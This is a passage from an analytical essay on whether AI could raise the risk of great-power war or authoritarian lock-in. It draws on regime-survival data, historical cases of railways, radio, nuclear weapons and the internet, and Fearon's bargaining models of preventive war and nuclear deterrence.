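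Nord and colleagues are more pessimistic about how these declines end. Of the 44 countries now autocratizing, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of those (54%) have already broken down. They conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to fail than to survive. The 54% is only a rough estimate of the chance of failure because it covers only declines still under way. It leaves out countries that have recovered, such as South Korea, and Turkey, where the decline ended in a stable autocracy. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the past two years, and some of them may still fail.

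### How autocracies end

A democratic breakdown leads to authoritarian consolidation only if the new regime lasts. The main data come from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), in which the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz trace 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as the group in power and its rules for choosing leaders, so a regime can outlive a dictator or fall without being replaced by a democracy. About half of all regime changes in their data replaced one autocracy with another.

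How long an autocracy lasts depends largely on who controls it. Geddes (1999) studied regimes that had already ended and found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes (those that depend on one ruler) about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. She argues that officers care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government, so when they disagree they often negotiate their withdrawal from power. Single-party regimes last longer, in her account, because rival factions usually gain more by sharing power than by splitting. These averages imply that the annual risk of a regime ending is roughly 11% for military regimes, 7% for personalist regimes and 4% for single-party regimes. The true risk for single-party regimes is probably lower, because the averages leave out regimes that were still in power, including China's.

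Autocrats' own allies overthrow them more often than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. AI could therefore make a regime much more durable if it replaced the soldiers and officials who might turn against the ruler.

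Succession gives those insiders a reason to act. If a dictator names a capable heir, the heir may try to take power early, but if he names nobody, his allies prepare for a struggle after his death. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem. The danger is greatest while the ruler is ageing and his allies are competing for position, since his death itself rarely destroys the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that 92% of their regimes survived. A ruling party or royal family can settle the succession by agreed rules, which may help explain why such regimes often outlast their leaders.

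Because many new autocracies don't last, the rate of breakdown overstates the rate of consolidation. A regime with a 7% annual risk of collapse has about a 48% chance of surviving for ten years. If consolidation means lasting ten years, perhaps half of all breakdowns would lead to it. V-Dem's data also suggest that many breakdowns are temporary. Treisman counts 40 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018, but says that only 15 democracies became autocracies between 2000 and 2020. The second figure apparently comes from comparing 2000 with 2020, which would leave out countries that broke down and recovered in between.

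Recent autocracies may also be less secure than those of the last century. Nord and colleagues cite work by Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, as evidence that today's wave of autocratization is longer and wider than that of the 1930s. But according to the analysis site Re: Russia, Lindberg also observes that today's wave is unfolding much more slowly and usually doesn't reach the same levels of consolidation and violence.

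No modern regime has achieved lock-in. The Soviet Communist Party lost power after 74 years, and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party lost the presidency after 71. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, longer than either. Some royal families have ruled for much longer, but their individual rulers could still be removed. The same dynasty has ruled Oman since the 1740s, yet in 1970 the sultan's son overthrew him with British help.

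A regime with the 4% annual risk of ending that is typical of single-party rule has less than a 2% chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance, it would have to cut that risk below 0.7% a year and keep it there through several successions. Democracies break down somewhere in the world almost every year, so past rates are a useful guide to how often they do, but not to the chance of lock-in.

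## What earlier technologies did to war and to government

Base rates measure how often great powers fight and democracies fail, but not how much a new technology can change those rates. The best-known comparisons for AI are railways, radio, nuclear weapons, the internet and industrialisation as a whole. Each changed both how states fought and how rulers governed, often in different directions.

### Railways and the mass army

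Before railways, supply limited the size of armies. Wagons had to carry ammunition as well as food, so most armies fed themselves from the land they crossed. An army of several million would soon have starved. Trains removed this limit, and the telegraph allowed commanders to control such large forces.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 to compare wartime armies before and after 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways in its Italian campaign. After that year, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points. That share had averaged 1.6% in the eighteenth century. The paper finds no similar jump after 1789, although many scholars trace the mass army to the French Revolution.

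The world wars account for much of this increase, so the two million overstates what had changed by 1870. Onorato and colleagues think it unlikely that governments built railways because they wanted large armies, since governments that expected war usually took control of their railways but did not lay more track. They also found that countries with longer networks mobilised more soldiers, though they don't claim to have proved that the railways were the reason.

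Great powers continued to go to war less often as their armies grew. In the same data, they were at war in 60% of years in the eighteenth century, 25% in the nineteenth and 23% in the twentieth. Railways made the worst wars much larger. Whether they also made war more likely depends mostly on how one explains the outbreak of war in 1914.

### German fears in 1914

Germany's plan for fighting France and Russia at the same time relied on Russia being slow to mobilise. Most of the German army was to defeat France in about six weeks and then travel east by train. Russia was already working to remove that advantage. In the winter of 1913–14 it secured large French loans for railways, including lines that would carry troops towards Germany, and it planned a major expansion of its army by 1917. The historian Norman Stone writes in *The Eastern Front* (1975) that Russian planners expected by then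 to send nearly 100 divisions to the front within 18 days of mobilisation, only three days behind Germany.

Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, saw this as a reason to fight soon. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later said that Moltke had told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, and that Germany should start a preventive war while it could still win.

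Railways may also have left politicians less able to decide whether to go to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that once one power mobilised, its rivals had to mobilise too or lose the war at the start. Germany's timetable was the most dangerous, because it required troops to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, hoping that Britain and France would stay neutral, asked Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of millions of men. After the war, General Hermann von Staab, who had worked in the army's railway department, wrote a book arguing that the railways could have moved the army east.

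In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg disputes Taylor's account, arguing that the leading politicians knew mobilisation would probably mean war and accepted the risk. If he is right, railways contributed to the war mainly by making Germany fear the future, not by starting a process that nobody could stop.

The fear of Russia seems the better-supported explanation, since German leaders expressed it repeatedly before the crisis. But the railways were only one reason for that fear. Russia also had a much larger population and a fast-growing economy, and Germany's main ally, Austria-Hungary, was getting weaker. Railways therefore contributed to the war but probably weren't necessary for it.

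### How railways changed power at home

Governments needed far more recruits to fill the new armies. Older conscription systems had usually let wealthier men buy a replacement or claim an exemption. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription, which ended these exceptions, to 1868 in Austria-Hungary, 1874 in Russia, 1905 in France and 1907 in Italy.

A ruler who needs millions of willing soldiers has to offer them something. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reprints the argument of the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni that mass armies led elites to take less from the population, provide more public goods and promote a common national identity. Their account begins in the late eighteenth century, before railways, so railways may have strengthened this bargain but did not create it. The bargain also did not always produce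 democracy, since the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both raised enormous armies.

During Russia's revolution of 1905, the railways helped both the government and its opponents. In October a railway strike spread across the empire and helped force Tsar Nicholas II to promise an elected parliament. In December workers in Moscow rose against the government. The line from St Petersburg was still running, and the tsar used it to send a guards regiment that crushed the uprising.

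The mass army has since declined. Onorato and colleagues find that after 1970, when precision weapons were becoming practical, the share of the population that great powers mobilised fell to about its pre-1859 level. They treat this with caution because great powers have fought few wars since then. If the need for soldiers did give ordinary people some influence over their rulers, precision weapons have probably reduced that influence, and weapons that need even fewer people would reduce it further.

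### Radio in Germany before and after January 1933

Radio is the best case for measuring how a technology affects domestic politics, because its signal reached some places and not others for reasons that had little to do with local politics. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used this variation to study the fall of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933.

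German broadcasting began in 1923 with music, lectures and weather. In 1929 the government added political news that favoured its own side, and it kept the Nazis and the Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. Within weeks they were broadcasting Nazi propaganda from the same transmitters to mostly the same listeners.

The researchers calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the location and power of each transmitter and the terrain in between. They compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with strong and weak signals, allowing for differences in population, social class and earlier voting. In 1928, before radio became political, they found no relationship between signal strength and support for the Nazis, which suggests that districts with good reception were not already unusual.

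Radio cost the Nazis an estimated 4.1 percentage points in the September 1930 election. The party won 18.2%, and without radio it would have won 22.3%. In March 1933, after only five weeks under Nazi control, radio raised the party's share by an estimated 2.9 points, from 41.0% to 43.9%. That was about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

The democratic government's broadcasts appear to have been more persuasive than the Nazis'. Adena and colleagues estimate that the government's broadcasts convinced 37% of their audience not to vote for extremists in 1930, and that Nazi radio convinced 10% to vote for the party in 1933. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly, because putting voters off a party is easier than winning them over. The Nazi campaign was also shorter, and many of the poor workers it was meant for didn't own a radio.

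Nazi radio may have given the government its majority in March 1933, when the party and its nationalist allies won 51.9% of the vote. Without the 2.9 points from radio, they would have won about 49%, assuming that none of those voters had chosen the allies instead. But Hitler needed two-thirds of the votes in parliament to gain the power to make laws by decree, and he got them by arresting Communists and winning over the Centre Party.

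Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among conservative politicians who thought they could control him, after his party's share of the vote had fallen to 33.1% in November 1932. Radio did not put him in office, but it helped him once he had power.

Radio probably helped Hitler again as he consolidated power. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the new party members in the first months of Nazi rule to radio, a much larger effect than they estimate for votes. People had strong practical reasons to join a party that was taking over the state, so some may have joined because they heard on the radio that the Nazis were winning, rather than because they believed what the Nazis said.

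The propaganda did not work everywhere, though. In places where hostility to Jews had deep historical roots, stronger radio reception was associated with more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and more deportations before 1942, many of which began with denunciations by neighbours. In places with little such history, it was associated with fewer of both. Listeners there apparently learned what kind of regime they had and turned against it.

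### Radio and the killing in Rwanda

The radio station RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993 with the support of extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority. After the president's assassination in April 1994, the extremists took over the government, and the station urged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. At least half a million Tutsis died before July.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much the station contributed to the violence. The hills block radio signals in some villages but not in neighbouring ones, in a pattern close to random. He compared each village's reception with the number of people prosecutors later charged with violent crimes there, about 509,000 in all.

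He attributes about 51,000 of these perpetrators, or 10%, to RTLM. The effect on organised militias was proportionally larger. The broadcasts led about 6,000 people to join militia violence in villages that could hear them and another 16,000 in neighbouring villages, apparently because local leaders who heard the station recruited people nearby. These two groups make up about 29% of the 77,000 people charged with militia crimes. The figures imply that the broadcasts accounted for only about 7% of participation in violence outside the militias. Reception of another station, which didn't call for genocide, had no effect.

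The design measures where people could hear RTLM, but not who listened or how they understood it. Prosecutions also measure participation imperfectly, since some perpetrators escaped charges and some charges were surely false. These problems make the 10% figure less certain, but the result is hard to dismiss entirely because the other station showed no effect.

Despite the broadcasts, a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the government in July, about three months after the extremists had taken over. The case is good evidence that radio can spread violence quickly through an existing organisation, but it provides little evidence about authoritarian consolidation.

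There is no comparable way to measure radio's effect on great-power war. Commanders used radio to direct tanks and aircraft, as in the German invasion of France in 1940. But all the great powers had radio by then, so researchers cannot compare them with great powers that lacked it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of one state gaining a military technology that its main rival lacked. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in those years, which is evidence that a temporary lead does not usually cause preventive war.

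The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and several American officers favoured attacking before the Soviets had a bomb. Preventive war never became policy. NSC-68, an American strategy document of April 1950, argued that it probably wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant. The air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, that year after he publicly offered to destroy the Soviet bomb sites.

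The reasons were practical as well as moral. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not force surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

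The monopoly is weaker evidence for restraint than it first appears, because the American lead was never large enough to make victory easy. A government that had an overwhelming lead and knew when it would end might have acted differently.

### The strike on China that Washington considered

The United States had a far larger advantage over China in the early 1960s, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China was still building its first. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how seriously American leaders considered destroying China's nuclear programme.

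President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and talked about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Documents show that his administration went beyond talk, although his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later denied it. The administration asked the Soviet Union for help in 1963, but the Soviets refused. It also discussed sabotage with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. In December 1963, a month after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

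A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, provided the main case against a strike. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to make little difference to the balance of power, because the United States could destroy China and China could not reach American territory. Chinese leaders would therefore remain cautious. In April 1964 he compared four ways to attack:

- an open American air raid
- an air raid by Taiwan
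- sabotage by agents already in China
- a parachute drop of about 100 commandos from Taiwan

None was likely to destroy the programme completely. Johnson thought that even a successful attack would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably have built better-defended underground sites. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and allies would condemn an unprovoked attack.

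The United States could not be sure of finding every target because its intelligence was too poor. Analysts had long assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but the one China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium.

Besides Robert Johnson's argument, there were other reasons for restraint. President Lyndon Johnson was facing an election and wanted to avoid a war with China, and the Soviet Union had again refused to cooperate. Kennedy had feared that China would become more aggressive after its nuclear test, but Burr and Richelson note that it did not. In 1969 the Soviet Union, then fighting China on their border, threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities, but it's unclear whether Moscow meant it.

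American leaders could tolerate waiting while the Soviet Union and China built the bomb, because they could expect deterrence to work afterward. German leaders in 1914 expected to lose a war against Russia once it was fully armed. If AI threatened to make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, its government would be closer to the German position than to the American one.

States have attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025. None of these was a great-power war, but they show that governments sometimes use preventive force when the target cannot retaliate on a large scale.

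### Nuclear weapons and domestic power

Nuclear weapons have affected domestic power less than they have affected war. They gave some leaders more personal authority. The American president, for example, can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval. The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb also created a lasting culture of secrecy and presidential control. American elections still removed presidents.

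A nuclear arsenal also makes foreign invasion less likely, which probably helps North Korea's government survive. It is much less useful against domestic opponents, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of warheads.

### The internet from liberation to censorship

In the 1990s many Western politicians expected the internet to weaken dictators. President Bill Clinton joked in 2000 that China's attempt to control it was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. The Arab uprisings of 2011, in which protesters organised partly through social media, seemed to confirm this view.

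There is good evidence that social media can increase protest. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network. VK first spread among its founder's fellow university students, so some cities adopted it early because those students happened to come from there. The researchers used these chance differences to estimate VK's effect on the protests that followed the 2011 parliamentary election. A 10% increase in the number of users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

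However, VK did not make its users more hostile to the government. Before the protests, support for the government was slightly higher in places where VK had spread further. The network seems to have helped people who already opposed the government to find one another and organise. By 2014 VK's founder had left and owners close to the Kremlin controlled the company.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of 3G coverage, the first kind of mobile network fast enough for ordinary internet use. They then compared how opinions changed in regions that gained coverage earlier and later.

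Approval of government fell as mobile internet spread. It helped people learn about real corruption. After scandals such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about hidden offshore wealth, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not benefit. Mobile internet thus helped voters hold governments to account, but it also helped some parties that later weakened democratic limits on their own power.

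Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet. It fell further where the government censored newspapers and television but left the internet free. A ruler could therefore avoid much of the damage by censoring the internet too, as China had done.

Chinese censors often left even harsh criticism of the government online, but removed posts that might bring people together for collective action. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found this by collecting posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, and published the results in 2013. The censors' choices made sense if protest was a greater danger to the regime than unpopularity.

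Censorship can also work when people have a way around it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not make students seek politically sensitive news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government. The students' lack of interest had helped the censors, as had the technical barrier.

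The internet's effect on great-power war is much less clear. States use it to spy on rivals and disrupt their computer systems, but no cyberattack has led to a great-power war. Only a few decades have passed, so this is weak evidence about the long-run risk.

### Industrialisation and the slow spread of technology

Industrialisation is probably the closest comparison for AI if AI eventually affects most of the economy. The most direct effect of industrialisation on war was to make weaker countries easier to conquer. The historian Daniel Headrick reports in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Most of those conquests were not great-power wars. Counting only great-power wars could likewise miss a large increase in domination by the strongest states as a result of AI.

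Industrialisation was compatible with almost any form of government. Britain gradually extended the vote as it industrialised, Germany industrialised under an emperor, and the Soviet Union built heavy industry under a one-party dictatorship. The sociologist Barrington Moore argued in *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) that whether a country became a democracy or a dictatorship depended on relations between landowners, peasants and the urban middle class. Rich democracies have rarely failed, so the economic growth that followed industrialisation may have protected existing democracies, but it did not reliably create new ones.

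Inventing a technology first has often mattered less than using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by quickly spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the economy, through many industries. The usual account instead credits dominance of the newest and fastest-growing industries. In Ding's account, how quickly a technology spreads depends largely on how many ordinary engineers a country trains.

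In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this partly to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American firms adopted computers more widely, and Japan never pulled ahead.

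This process usually takes decades. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only in the 1920s, after factory owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines.

If AI follows this pattern, national power will shift gradually, and no government will face a moment when it must fight or fall permanently behind. That would make preventive war less likely. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to suggest that AI's military effects will also be broad and slow.

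Slow diffusion is more reassuring about great-power war than about authoritarian consolidation, because repression may require much less diffusion than economic leadership. A government that wants to monitor its opponents has to equip its police and security services, not every factory. Even so, slow diffusion may not prevent a shift in military power. Nuclear weapons changed the military balance without spreading through the economy, and an AI system that could find submarines or disable a rival's computers might do the same.

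### The cases side by side

The table gives a rough judgement of each technology's effects. The delay is the time between a technology's first practical use and its first large political or military effect.

| Technology | Great-power war | Power at home | Delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Larger wars; contributed to German fears in 1914 | Mixed: helped troops and strikers, and increased the need for willing soldiers | About 30 years to major military use, over 80 to 1914 | Good for army size, disputed for 1914 |
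| Radio | Unclear | Helped whoever controlled the stations | 7 years in Germany; months for RTLM in Rwanda | Strong for votes, fairly strong for violence, weak for regime survival |
| Nuclear weapons | Probably rarer, but potentially far deadlier | More executive power; protection from invasion but not from collapse | Almost none | Good for the decisions not to attack, moderate for deterrence |
| Internet | No clear effect so far | Weakened governments where it was free; censorship prevented much of this | About 20 years | Strong for approval and protest, weak for regime survival |
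| Industrialisation | Deadlier but not more frequent; easier conquest of weak states | No consistent direction | Several decades | Weak, because so much else changed |

Earlier technologies' effect on governments' control over their citizens reversed more often than their effect on the risk of war. Radio first helped a democracy and then a dictatorship, and the internet helped protesters until governments learned to censor it. Someone studying radio only up to 1932 would have concluded that it protected democracy. Early judgements about AI could be wrong in the same way.

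### Why there is no clean base rate

Railways show why we can't put an average figure on how much a major new technology raises the annual risk of great-power war. The result depends on when the technology's age is said to begin. Levy's list has eight great-power wars between 1816 and 1945. If the railway age begins in 1859, one of them started in the 43 years before and seven in the 87 years from then on. The rate rises from 2.3% a year to 8%, so railways seem to have more than tripled the risk. But if the railway age begins in 1871, after Prussia had used trains to defeat France, four wars started in the 55 years before and four in the 75 years from then on, so the rate falls from 7.3% to 5.3%.

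Both dates are defensible, but neither result is strong evidence. Even if the risk of war had been constant, there was about a 20% chance that no more than one of the eight wars would fall before 1859. The telegraph, better rifles and German unification also came in those decades, and the data can't separate their effects.

Fame influences the choice of cases, as it does in Allison's list of rising powers, because people already associate railways, radio and the bomb with a war or a dictatorship. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 technologies chosen because they transformed whole economies. The list omits radio and nuclear weapons but includes the iron steamship, mass production and lean production, which few people would think to study for their effects on dictators. A forecaster who started from that list would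 find more technologies with small or unclear political effects.

The same problem affects cases of preventive war. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and China but attacked neither. If the chance of war had been 50% each time, two peaceful outcomes would still occur 25% of the time. Adding Germany in 1914 and the Soviet threat to China in 1969 gives one war in four cases, with a 95% interval for the rate of war from under 1% to about 81%. Including less famous cases would lower the rate. In 1904, for example, the British admiral John Fisher proposed a surprise attack on the growing German fleet, and King Edward VII told him he must be mad.

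The best-designed studies measure smaller outcomes, so they don't solve this problem. They compare places within the same country or period that had more or less of a technology. This is a reliable way to estimate its effect on votes, protests or violence, but it cannot show how the technology affected a decision that a national leader made once for the whole country, such as Hindenburg's appointment of Hitler or Germany's declaration of war on Russia. If radio shifted the vote by three percentage points, that could greatly change the chance of dictatorship in one election but not affect it in another.

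## Why AI could lead great powers to war, and why it might not

Even the winner of a war usually loses soldiers and money, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway.

He found two main reasons. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have a motive to exaggerate, so neither side can be sure which bargain the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem. Two governments may agree exactly about who is stronger today and still fail to settle, because a side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the terms later, and no world government exists to enforce them. AI could make both problems worse.

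### A bargain that nobody can enforce

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region, and one of them is declining. It would win a war this year with probability *p*, but from next year its chance would be only *q*. The winner would keep everything from then on. The cost of the war to the declining state, spread evenly over all the years that follow, is *c* a year. A benefit next year counts for *d* times as much as the same benefit now, so a steady 1 a year is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total. Fighting now is therefore worth

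(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state will be stronger and will concede only just enough to prevent a war, which is *q* − *c* a year. The declining state fights now if

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(*q* − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

A negative value of *q* − *c* counts as zero, because the rising state can't take more than everything.

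With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, war is worth 5 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 1.9, so it attacks despite a 40% chance of losing everything. Peace would give the two states benefits worth 10, which they could divide in many ways that both would prefer to war. But the declining state can't trust its rival to keep to any of those divisions once the balance of power has changed. As Fearon puts it, such a state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

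The result changes if war is destructive enough. For these values of *p*, *q* and *d*, the declining state stops wanting to fight once *c* reaches 0.5. At a nuclear-scale *c* of 0.6, war is worth nothing and waiting is worth 1. Fearon's short version of the condition leaves out the floor at zero, so it would wrongly imply that war is the better choice even at that level.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the state's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but by four percentage points a year over ten years. War in the first year is still worth 5, but waiting is now worth up to 5.14, because the state keeps most of its bargaining power for a while and the rising state can avert war by making concessions each year. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

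War is also less attractive in Powell's model than in Fearon's. In Fearon's model the rising state makes all the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting, whereas in Powell's the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. If both states care a great deal about the future, a war that destroys 10% of the prize is then worth starting only to prevent a shift in power of more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, no shift is large enough to make it worthwhile.

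### Fear of a rival's decisive advantage

AI enters this model mainly through *q*. If one country's AI systems began to improve themselves, a small lead could become overwhelming within months, and a rival might expect its chance of winning any later conflict to fall close to zero. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that a government might risk nuclear war to prevent this, just as the United States risked one in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take this risk if the leading country's systems were visibly undergoing such an "intelligence explosion".

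This fear could also reduce *c*, because *c* is the cost of war relative to what is at stake. A war far too destructive to fight over a region might seem tolerable to a government that expected to lose its independence. A government might also choose a limited attack. If a strike on data centres had a one-in-five chance of setting off a war that cost 0.6, and cost little otherwise, its expected cost would be about 0.12. That is close to the cost in the first example, in which the declining state attacked.

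The strike would also have to work. American planners in 1964 doubted that an attack would stop China's nuclear programme for long, and an AI programme may be harder to destroy because engineers can copy models and move work to other data centres.

Karl Mueller, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new motive to use force and deterrence also failed. Leaders' beliefs about AI would matter more than how fast it actually advances. China's leaders, for example, might not want to attack American AI projects if they were content to let American companies lead and then copy them. Mueller doesn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the 2030s, and assumes that countries would need more than a few years to build it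 into their economies and armed forces. Even if AGI arrives sooner than he expects, that delay would spread the fall in *q* over several years, which favours peace.

Other RAND researchers are also sceptical. Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues titled a 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Rendall and colleagues, citing a related paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but could also leave them unprepared for other dangers.

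Fearon's model takes the coming shift in power as given. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that governments choose to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it. War becomes possible when a government can hide the investment, because it may try to finish a weapon before anyone notices. A rival that fears this may attack without good evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

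AI fits this theory only partly. A government can hardly hide a very large data centre, but it can hide a better training method. The same computers can also serve a hospital or an air force. Private companies build AI to make money, so a government may be unable or unwilling to stop them just because a rival feels threatened.

Preventive war over AI looks unlikely in most years, because the attacking government would have to believe that its position was about to collapse, that a strike would prevent this, and that it could survive the retaliation. Germany's leaders reasoned this way in 1914, but American leaders later relied on deterrence. The risk could still be serious for a short time if a government saw its rival's AI improving rapidly. Much depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI.

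### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon argued in the Perry World House volume that nuclear deterrence would survive AI. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned without a rehearsal. No computer could reliably estimate the chance of success, because the necessary test data wouldn't exist. The defender could also make the search harder with decoys. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where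 enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

A cyberattack might disable a country's nuclear command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also cut these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

Defence is harder still, because a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. It apparently did so partly because of American missile defences.

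If Fearon is right, AI could make a country much richer and its army much better without letting it conquer a nuclear-armed rival. This would hold even against North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. In the auction, the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

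Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that whoever builds AGI first will automatically rule the world, but it gives less reason to expect peace. He expects well-designed nuclear forces to survive, but a country with few warheads or submarines might need years to improve its forces. He accepts that new weapons could make a first strike somewhat more promising, and that the arms race to restore deterrence would be dangerous too. He sees the main danger as mutual fear in a crisis, when each side worries that the other is about to strike.

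His 1995 model shows when such fear makes a stable peace impossible. A state's chance of winning is *f* if it attacks first and *s* if it is attacked first. If *f* − *s* is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, at least one of them will always want to attack, whatever bargain they have made. Suppose *f* is 0.7, *s* is 0.3 and war costs each side 0.1. The advantage of attacking first is 0.4 and the combined cost is 0.2, so peace fails. If war instead cost each side 0.6, the combined cost would be 1.2, which is more than the largest possible advantage of 1. AI would be especially dangerous if it led both governments to believe that a first strike would prevent most retaliation, because they would then expect a larger advantage from attacking first and a lower cost of war.

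Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced this extreme case. He argues that even in July 1914 they didn't think the advantage of striking first made war unavoidable. More often, such an advantage leaves fewer bargains that both sides would accept, so other disputes become harder to settle.

### Doubt about who is stronger

During the Cold War, the superpowers could count each other's missiles from satellite photographs. AI is harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who was ahead. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks.

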